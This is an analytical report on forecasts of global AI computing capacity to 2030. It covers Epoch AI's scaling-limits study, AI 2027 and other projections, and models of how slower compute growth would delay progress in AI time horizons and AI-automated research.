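The simplest way to project computing capacity is to measure a growth rate and extend it. This requires no knowledge of factories or power grids, but it assumes that whatever drove the growth will continue. Small differences in the rate also lead to large differences in the projection after a few years. If additions kept growing from 2025 at the 3.3× a year that Epoch AI estimated in January 2026, the stock would reach about 690 million H100e at the end of 2028. At the 2.5× a year that Epoch AI reported in October, it would reach half that. The October rate is lower mainly because it leaves out the surge of 2023.

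A projection can also be wrong because of its starting assumptions. One of Epoch AI's projections of American data-centre power assumed that the United States would keep 50% of the world's AI capacity. Customs records later suggested a share of about 72%. At that share, the United States would need over 40% more power than projected for the same world total.

Forecasters can project capacity by adding up what companies plan to build. The planned capacities in Epoch AI's June 2026 list of large data centres add up to about 29 million H100e by spring 2028. The list covered only 26% of the world's running capacity in March 2026. If it covers the same share in 2028, about 110 million H100e will be running worldwide by then. That estimate could be too high if construction is delayed, or too low because companies have yet to announce some of the sites that will open by 2028.

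A third approach is to estimate how much growth each input, such as power or chips, allows and take the lowest limit. This can reveal a slowdown before it shows up in any trend. But supply is less fixed than such estimates suggest, because scarcity raises prices, and buyers then pay for new factories or find substitutes. The forecaster may also leave out the input that turns out to matter most.

### Epoch AI's 2024 study of the limits

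The best-known study of this kind is Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024. It asked how large a training run could be by 2030. The largest runs at the time used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and training compute was growing about 4× a year. Six more years at that pace would give

5 × 10²⁵ × 4⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

Epoch AI calculated separate limits for power, chips, data and the delays that arise when chips exchange results. It gave each input a range of values and ran a simulation that drew from those ranges many times. Some inputs were correlated, so that, for example, fast growth in chip production tended to occur with fast growth in power.

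| Limit | What would be available by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100e for one run | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion–20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays between chips | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The study concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, so the trend could continue until then. Such a run would exceed GPT-4's in compute by about the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. Developers would probably reach the limit on power first, then the limit on chips.

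### Power: more supply than the study allowed for

To estimate how much power such a run would need, the study started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Those chips and their supporting equipment needed 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large. The study expected chips to do four times as much computing per watt by 2030, a switch to 8-bit numbers to double that, and training runs to last three times as long. The power needed would then grow by a factor of

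5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 210

which comes to about 6 GW.

This estimate still looks reasonable. A nine-month run of that size needs roughly 14 million H100e, which would draw nearly 12 GW at the efficiency of Nvidia's GB200. If computing per watt keeps rising 1.34× a year, the same capacity would draw about 4.5 GW by early 2030, or roughly 6 GW with cooling.

The study's estimate of supply was much too low. American data centres of all kinds had a capacity of about 40 GW in 2024, and the study's central case projected growth of 15% a year, to 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary data centres would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. But the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 already need about 30 GW, and those sold in 2026 need about as much again. With 72% of capacity going to the United States, American AI data centres should pass 30 GW around the end of 2026, even if chips take two quarters to install.

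Epoch AI had cautiously relied on forecasts by utilities and independent analysts because it could not tell how much an aggressive effort to build more power would achieve. It also calculated that developers could afford such an effort. Paying for new gas plants would add about 20% to the cost of H100s, rising to about 40% of chip costs by 2030, because the price of a given amount of computing was falling faster than the power needed to run it. Developers have since built many of their own gas plants.

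The projected range for a single campus has held up well so far. Two sites already have about 1 GW of IT power, and Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should have about 2.3 GW in 2028.

### Chips: close to the upper end of the range

The study projected that the number of AI chips produced would grow 30% to 100% a year and that the speed of new chips would rise 44% a year. Together, these rates imply that additions to computing capacity would grow 1.9× to 2.9× a year. The actual rate of about 2.5× since 2024 is in the upper half of that range.

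Several of the numbers behind the range were too low. The study cited expectations that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated sales of 2.7 million H100s and H200s that year. TSMC had announced plans to expand its packaging capacity by 60% a year through 2026, but nearly doubled it in 2025. The study projected that the supply of leading-edge wafers would grow 5% to 20% a year, but it grew at least 30% in 2025.

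In the study's median case, a single developer could use 100 million H100e for one run. This implies a world stock of about 385 million, given the study's assumption that such a run could get about 26% of the world's chips. If additions keep growing 2.5× a year, the stock will reach that level in early 2029. By the study's estimate, about 100 million H100e worldwide would be enough for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The world would have that many in 2028 even if annual sales stopped growing after 2026.

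The study did not include a separate limit for EUV machines, which now look like one of the most likely limits around 2030. The chip forecast could therefore still prove too high for the last years of the decade.

### Data and delays

The study estimated that the indexed web contained about 500 trillion tokens, over 30 times as many as the largest known training sets. By the square-root rule described earlier, 30 times as much data allows a training run 900 times as large, or up to 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Images and video would add about 400 trillion tokens, if each image or second of video counted as 22 tokens of text.

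That conversion rate is little more than a guess, and Epoch AI gave a range of 2 to 290 for it. Villalobos and colleagues put the web's images and video at 1,650 trillion tokens, about four times Epoch AI's estimate. Using their figure would allow a training run nearly six times as large.

Public evidence from late 2026 is not enough to determine how much the supply of data will limit training. The study deliberately left out synthetic data, but estimated that generating it with a strong model might double the computing needed for a run. If synthetic data works beyond mathematics and programming, a shortage of human-written text should not prevent a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

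The limit from delays comes from the time a batch of text takes to pass through a model. Each layer requires four multiplications of large tables of numbers on the way forward and the equivalent of four on the way back. Within a server of eight chips, each multiplication and the exchange of its results take at least 13.7 microseconds, so each layer takes

8 × 13.7 ≈ 110 microseconds

The study assumed a delay of 120 microseconds per layer and batches of 60 million tokens. Under those assumptions, the largest model that developers could train in nine months would have 700 trillion weights and, by implication, about 850 layers. Each batch would take a tenth of a second, and the run would use about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. The longer delays between servers, of up to 400 microseconds per layer, would lower that total to about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

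The study suggested connecting more chips directly to each other, and Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks have since eased the problem. Even the study's low estimate of the largest training run that delays would allow was 15 times the size of the projected run, so this limit is unlikely to matter before 2030.

### Will anyone train a model that large?

Grok 4's training run is still the largest with a published estimate, and it used nearly three times as much compute as growth of 4× a year from August 2024 would have implied. From Grok 4's level, the largest run would need to grow only about 3× a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030, but it is unclear whether developers have kept up that pace.

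The study's weakest assumption is that a company could put 80% of its computing into one training run. OpenAI's final training runs probably take about 5% of its computing. If a developer instead had a quarter of the world's chips and used a fifth of them for its largest run, that run would use 5% of the world's stock. The run needs 14 million H100e, so the world's stock would have to reach 280 million. That would happen in late 2028 if sales keep growing 2.5× a year, but not until 2033 if they stay at their 2026 level.

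Epoch AI said it was estimating what would be feasible and left open whether companies would want to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the necessary chips. The hardware for such a training run will probably exist by 2030. It is much less certain that anyone will use it this way, because developers can often earn more by using the same chips to serve customers.

Another projection, from Epoch AI, was that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The first in its data was Grok 3, in February 2025. The count could keep rising even if the largest training runs stopped growing, because more developers would reach the threshold. The projection will be hard to check while companies keep the details of their training runs secret.

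### AI 2027's forecast of the stock

In April 2025, AI 2027 projected that the world's stock would grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to 100 million H100e. It based this projection, a growth rate of 2.25× a year, on bottlenecks in chip supply. The table applies that rate to a starting stock of 10 million H100e and compares the results with the estimates from chip sales described earlier.

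| Date | AI 2027's path (million H100e) | Estimate from sales (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 18 | 20 |
| Mid-2026 | 28 | about 31 |
| End of September 2026 | 34 | nearly 40 |

The forecast has been about 10% to 15% too low, which is very good for a quantity that roughly quadrupled in 18 months. Epoch AI later fitted a growth rate of 3.3× a year to its sales data, which would have taken the stock from the same starting point to 60 million by September 2026. Studying the bottlenecks therefore worked better here than extending that rate. However, both numbers in the last column for 2026 are extrapolations and could be off by several million.

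The stock now needs to grow about 2.1× a year to reach 100 million on time. If additions keep growing 2.5× a year, it will reach that level around autumn 2027. It would miss the target only if 2027 sales were not much higher than 2026 sales, which looks unlikely because the hyperscalers plan to spend more.

### The leading AI supercomputer in 2030

Pilz and colleagues projected the size of the largest single AI system. They fitted trends to 57 systems that started running between 2019 and early 2025, each among the world's ten fastest when it started. They extended those trends from xAI's Colossus, the leader in March 2025.

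| | March 2025 | Growth per year | June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 200,000 | 1.6× | 2 million |
| Hardware cost | $7 billion | 1.9× | $200 billion |
| Power | 300 MW | 1.9–2.0× | 9 GW |
| 16-bit FLOP per second | 2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5× | 2 × 10²² |

The last figure equals about 20 million H100e, as much as chipmakers had sold in total by the end of 2025.

So far the largest sites have grown faster than the 2.5× trend. On that trend, the largest site would have had about 0.9 million H100e in November 2026, but Epoch AI's newest estimate for Colossus 2 is 1.48 million. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million at the start of 2028, compared with 2.7 million on the trend. The largest site's capacity would then need to only double each year to reach 20 million by mid-2030.

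The projection was low partly because the data included government machines. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading company systems had grown 2.7× a year and government ones only 1.9×. Companies now build all the largest sites, so their rate was the better guide, though still somewhat too low.

Costs have also risen faster than projected. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle campus had a capital cost of $35 billion in spring 2026, when it had about 700,000 H100e. The projected trend put hardware costs at about $13 billion for that date. Even if buildings and power equipment made up half of the $35 billion, the hardware would have cost $17.5 billion.

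The number of chips is the least useful of the four measures, because buyers of faster chips need far fewer for the same amount of computing. If New Carlisle used only Trainium2 chips, which are about two-thirds as fast as an H100, it already had about a million of them in spring 2026, more than two years ahead of the trend.

Power has stayed closest to the projection. On a trend of doubling every 13 months, the leading site would need about 2.3 GW in the second quarter of 2028, almost exactly what Epoch AI expects at Fairwater in Wisconsin. If the 300 MW figure for Colossus included cooling, Fairwater would be about 30% above the trend. Training compute could stay on trend even if nobody builds a 9 GW campus, because companies could train a model across several sites.

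### Two paths to the end of 2028

The range of forecasts is easiest to judge against the two simple paths in the table. Both start from a stock of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. The stock tripled that year, so about 13.3 million of it was new. Both paths assume that 2026 additions are 2.5 times as large, or 33.3 million. After that, annual additions either keep growing 2.5× a year or stay at 33.3 million.

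| End of | Stock if additions grow 2.5× a year (million H100e) | Stock if additions stay at the 2026 level (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 53 | 53 |
| 2027 | 137 | 87 |
| 2028 | 345 | 120 |

The 2026 figure is about 10% higher than the 49 million used above to compare interruptions. The earlier estimate extended sales from the last quarter of 2025, when they had hardly grown, while this one multiplies the whole year's sales. The size of the gap from such a small change in method is a fair indication of how uncertain estimates of the current stock are.

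By the end of 2028, the stock of computing capacity is almost three times as large on the faster path as on the slower one. If price-performance keeps improving at its recent rate, flat sales of capacity would mean spending falls by about 30% a year, so the slower path represents a serious downturn or a physical limit on supply.

The upper path involves adding 208 million H100e of capacity in 2028, which would need about 100 GW of electricity. It also assumes spending grows about 70% a year for two more years. If chip purchases instead followed analysts' forecasts for hyperscaler capex (growth of about 40% in 2027 and 10% in 2028) and price-performance rose 45% a year, the stock would be about 120 million H100e at the end of 2027 and 230 million at the end of 2028. Analysts have underestimated this spending before, but suppliers would struggle to deliver everything the upper path requires.

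### Forecasts from 2026

On 29 July 2026, the *New York Times* reported that the world had about 20 million AI chips and was on pace for about 200 million by the end of 2028, as quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. It based the estimate on Epoch AI's data and a doubling time of nine months. The 20 million figure counts H100 equivalents, not physical chips, and dates from the end of 2025. Doubling every nine months from then would give 320 million by the end of 2028.

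The published number may still prove more accurate. The stock would have to grow about 2.15× a year to rise from 20 million at the end of 2025 to 200 million at the end of 2028, so it could get there even if growth slowed moderately.

In a rougher forecast in May, Josh You of Epoch AI expected capacity to grow 2× to 3× in a year, given growth of about 70% in AI spending and the historical improvement of about 30% a year in chips' cost-effectiveness. Together, these rates imply 2.2× growth, while capacity had roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists 2.6× growth for the latest year, which is in the middle of his range, but the range was wide enough that it would also have covered a substantial slowdown.

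Market researchers expect much slower growth in spending. Chip Briefing quotes a forecast by the research firm IDC that investment in AI infrastructure will rise from $318 billion in 2025 to more than $1 trillion in 2029, or about 33% a year. S&P Global (2026) projects that in 2030 infrastructure revenue will be $532 billion from inference, $336 billion from training and $295 billion from preparing data. The total would be about 3.5 times the 2025 level, or growth of 28% a year.

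These totals are hard to reconcile with current spending. Epoch AI expected global AI capex to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, three years before IDC's date. The firms may define AI infrastructure more narrowly, but the growth rates they forecast are also less than half of what the hyperscalers plan for 2026. The forecasts would be right only if spending growth slowed sharply soon after 2026. S&P Global expects inference spending to grow almost twice as fast as training spending and to overtake it in 2027. If so, training compute would grow more slowly than the hardware stock.

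### Who expects a marked slowdown?

The *Compute Forecast* on the website Europe 2031 projects that growth in the world's AI capacity will slow to 1.25× a year by 2031, from about 2.2× now and 3.4× in the past. It attributes the slowdown to supply bottlenecks, mainly in EUV lithography. In 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, estimated that AI capacity would reach 435 GW by 2030. Europe 2031 reports that the group's forthcoming work also assumes slower growth than its 2025 estimate did.

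If the growth factor falls in equal steps from 2.2× in 2026 to 1.25× in 2031, the stock will reach about 160 million H100e by the end of 2028, less than half the total on the 2.5× path.

Limits on lithography are a good reason to expect slower growth by 2030, but probably not growth as slow as 1.25× a year. Total computing capacity would grow about that slowly in 2031 if the amount added each year stopped increasing after 2028, but chipmakers will still be adding EUV machines then. Even if ASML's output stays flat, the number of machines in use should grow by about a fifth a year around 2030, and each wafer should yield 1.25 to 1.5 times as much computing as the year before. The amount added each year could then grow 1.5× to 1.8× annually, even if AI were already using every machine. For total capacity to grow only 1.25× a year, spending would also have to weaken, or owners would have to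 scrap many old chips.

The essay *Slowdown After 2028* projects that growth in training compute will become three to four times slower after 2027 to 2029, so that an increase as large as the one in the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years. If training compute now grows 5× a year, it would then grow 1.5× to 1.7× a year, only slightly more than the 1.45× that better price-performance would provide if budgets stayed flat.

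The essay also predicts that natural text will run out at about the same time. It argues that current methods of training models to reason probably don't create many new abilities, but bring out what the models had already learned. Developers would then have less reason to pay for much larger training runs. The timing fits the data estimates discussed earlier, but as noted there, a shortage of text could also increase demand for computing.

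In early 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic said they could keep expanding reasoning training at its early pace for only one or two more years before reaching the limits of their computing infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. This training could grow tenfold without much new hardware while it used only a small part of a developer's chips, but once it uses a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the developer's total supply of chips. The companies' statements imply that they should reach that point in 2026 or early 2027, but they publish too little to show whether they have.

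Other forecasters think growth can last until 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that investment, hardware, energy and data could all continue on their existing trends. It names a change in investors' mood, strict regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible causes of a slowdown. It also considers that growth could speed up if AI automates much of its own research and development. Unlike Europe 2031, it treats a slowdown as a risk and continued growth as the likelier outcome. For the next two years the evidence favours continued growth, though probably at less than 2.5× a year by 2028. For 2029 and 2030, forecasters have to assume that chipmakers find ways around the limits on EUV machines and that buyers can pay for several trillion dollars of hardware. There is not much evidence yet for either assumption.

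## How much would slower computing growth slow AI progress?

Slower growth in computing would probably slow AI progress, but estimates of how much differ widely. In the most direct model, halving the growth rate of a developer's computing halves the pace of progress. If algorithms would improve regardless of computing growth, the pace falls by only about a quarter. AI systems that do AI research might offset more of the loss, but there is too little data to estimate how much.

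More computing makes AI more capable in three ways. Developers can train larger models on more data. They can run more experiments to find algorithms that get more out of the same training compute. They can also use more compute for inference, letting a finished model work longer on each task, for example by trying several solutions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats training, experiments and inference as separate inputs because a shortage of any one could hold back progress.

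### A model that ties progress to computing

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measure progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a given success rate. The research organisation METR found that the horizon for software tasks at 50% success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The paper's model has two equations:

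time horizon = F(A × C)

yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute and E is the compute used for experiments. A measures how good the algorithms are. If A doubles, half the training compute gives the same result. The exponent β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve, and λ reflects how much running more experiments helps.

When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. Time horizons and computing have both grown at steady rates, which in this model means that F is a power law: each doubling of A × C multiplies the horizon by the same factor. If training and experiments keep constant shares of a developer's research computing, then

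growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of computing

The paper estimates γ at about 0.45, so doubling training compute alone makes the horizon about 1.4 times as long. Growth rates are compared on a logarithmic scale, so half of 4× a year is 2× a year. If a developer's computing growth slowed that much, the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

The slowdown projection is based on OpenAI's own spending forecasts to 2030, as The Information reported them in September 2025, with the assumptions that growth then stays at its 2029–2030 rate and that computing per dollar keeps improving as it did from 2018 to 2025. The projected path stays close to the old trend until about 2028 and then falls below it. A one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80% success arrives seven years later than on the old trend.

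A slowdown would delay harder milestones more because more of the doublings they require would come after it begins. If each doubling took 14 months instead of seven, a milestone that needs two more doublings would arrive 14 months late, and one that needs eight would arrive 56 months late.

The steady growth of time horizons comes from measurements, but the computing figures are rougher because Whitfill and colleagues had to guess which chips OpenAI used and how efficiently. They tested the power law on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share nearly the same algorithms. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after they corrected for how efficiently each model used its training compute. The fit is good, but it covers only two families, and the researchers inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks.

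The curve also flattened slightly for the largest models. Accounting for this increased the projected delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the recent doubling time at about four months, so the calendar dates for a one-month horizon may well be too late on either path. One of the project's forecasters suspects that the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning since 2024 caused the speed-up. If so, the speed-up would fade as that expansion reaches the limits described earlier.

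### If algorithms improve anyway

The link between experiments and algorithms is the model's weakest part because the authors assumed it, partly for simplicity. The assumption rules out the possibility that AI researchers speed up progress without more chips.

They estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2× to 37×. Suppose this pace continued however little computing developers had. If the growth of computing then fell from 4× to 2× a year, time horizons would grow at

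(ln 2 + ln 3.5) ÷ (ln 4 + ln 3.5) ≈ 0.74

of their former rate, a loss of 26% instead of 50%.

Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which algorithms depend on human researchers as well as experiments. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6× a year. If that continued, halving computing growth would slow the growth of time horizons by about 45%. The table starts from a doubling time of seven months and computing growth of 4× a year.

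| Algorithms depend on | Doubling time if computing grows 2× a year | Eventual doubling time if computing stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments only | 14 months | keeps lengthening |
| Experiments and researchers | about 13 months | several years |
| Neither | 9–10 months | 15 months |

History can't easily show which row is right, because computing, staff and algorithms all grew together. One clue is that some algorithms pay off only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others which found that the algorithms for a model's initial training on text improved 2.5× a year at the largest scale but only 1.5× at small scale. In an extreme version of this idea,

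capability = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. With T fixed, better algorithms help only until A equals T. After that, a developer would need more chips to benefit from further ideas.

But developers may have found so many large-scale algorithms because they expected to have more computing every year. With a fixed supply, they would have reason to look for methods that work well in small training runs, as university researchers already do. In that case, algorithms would depend less on chips than past progress suggests.

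Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes an attempt to test this directly. The researchers classed algorithms as dependent on computing if they appeared only in the largest models, then tested some of them at small scale. They had too little computing to test a full mixture-of-experts model, a design that uses only some of its weights for each token. Small tests like these are unreliable for judging algorithms that work only at large scale.

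### Can AI researchers replace experiments?

The opposing view is that AI systems will do so much research that scarce chips hardly matter. Better algorithms let a developer run more and better AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers then find still better algorithms. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Tom Davidson argues there is a good chance that a shortage of computing would not slow this process until its late stages.

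Whether he is right depends largely on how well thinking can replace experiments. A researcher with more time can choose experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. But at some point an idea has to be tried on a large model, and no amount of thinking provides the chips. Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If computing K and research labour L matter equally, then

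research effort = (½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

If AI increased research labour a hundredfold while computing stayed fixed, research effort would grow about 30-fold with σ = 2 but only double with σ = 0.5. In the second case, even unlimited labour couldn't raise research effort further.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the companies bought more of it per employee. Their response implies σ = 2.58, which means that labour and computing can easily replace each other.

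The result reverses if progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. Each of these experiments needed more computing as the models grew. Counting them instead of raw computing gives σ = −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

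Neither estimate deserves much weight. The data include only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. The authors also assumed that every company's research computing was always one-third of its training compute, which fixes the number of large experiments in advance. They warn that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. A newer model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), assumes that research tasks can't easily replace one another, but it doesn't include the computing that experiments need.

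Cunningham and colleagues avoid the problem by asking how much AI already helps. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Progress can speed up without any growth in chips or staff if

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1

The index rises 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. The calculation uses a return to research of 1, because algorithms and research inputs have both grown about 3× a year. Each point must then raise research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or 15%.

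For comparison, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which implies a productivity gain of about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). The authors think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. They also expect the gain per point to be rising, so the threshold could be reached later. For now, AI assistance would only partly offset the effect of slower computing growth on AI progress.

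Letting AI agents work longer on a research problem seems to bring quickly diminishing returns. METR had agents search for ways to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors, whose labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% speed-up, kept finding improvements for longer. The pattern for the agents comes from a single run on one task, so it is only weak evidence of how larger research projects would go.

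### How the AI Futures Project treats a slowdown

The AI Futures Project's timeline model includes both sides of this dispute. In the model, algorithmic progress depends on coding, computing for experiments and "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. The project also assumes that growth in computing and staff will slow.

Its December 2025 update moved the predicted arrival of an AI that outperforms a leading company's best programmers from January 2027 to December 2031, using one forecaster's median settings. Slower growth in computing and staff accounts for about one year of the delay. Counting experiments as an input, which the earlier model did not do, accounts for about another year. A smaller expected benefit from automating research adds two more years, and changes to other settings add the last year.

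Once AI does all the coding in this model, speeding up coding further helps little, because the developer runs short of chips for experiments. Better research taste still helps because it makes each experiment more valuable. In the median case, though, if only taste improves, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and a shortage of chips would matter much less.

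These percentages are a model's estimates, and AI Futures Project states that only some of the model's settings come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the model's sensitivity to one of its 33 settings, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Changing that setting can move the forecast for full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. The effect of slower computing growth is small compared with that uncertainty.

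### Why the effect would come late

Developers would keep making progress for some time even if they got no new chips, by using their existing chips for one training run after another. If a developer's training capacity had been growing 4× a year and then stopped growing, the total computing it had ever used for training would still grow about 2.4× in the first year, 1.6× in the second and 1.4× in the third.

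If computing stopped growing, experiments would also continue at a constant rate, but new ideas would get harder to find. In Whitfill and colleagues' equation, with β set to 1 for illustration, algorithmic improvement would slow from 3.5× a year to 1.7× a year after one year without growth in computing, and to 1.4× a year after two.

Losing chips would be much worse than not getting more. The essay *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* uses a modified version of the AI Futures Project's model to compare a company whose computing stays fixed with one that loses nine-tenths of it. Progress is about six times slower at the second company, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. It is not ten times slower because the company keeps its best model, and research effort falls by less than computing does. If effort falls by a factor of f, the long-run slowdown is

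N = (f × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

With f = 4 and β = 1, for example, N is √40, or about 6.3. The calculation treats all training as one continuous run, so a company that had to train a new model from scratch would lose more time.

Flat spending would slow progress less than a freeze would. As described earlier, the world's computing stock would still grow 1.9× in the first year and 1.6× in the third, down from about 2.6× a year. If a developer's computing followed that path and progress slowed in proportion, time horizons would grow at about two-thirds of their former rate in the first year and half in the third.

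Orders placed before a slowdown would delay its effects further. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates a lead time of four to five years for a new leading-edge chip factory. New capacity would therefore keep arriving after companies cut their plans, but reversing those cuts would also take years.

Users would notice a shortage of inference computing much sooner. A developer without enough chips has to immediately limit how often people use its models or how long the models work on each task, even if its next model is still on schedule.
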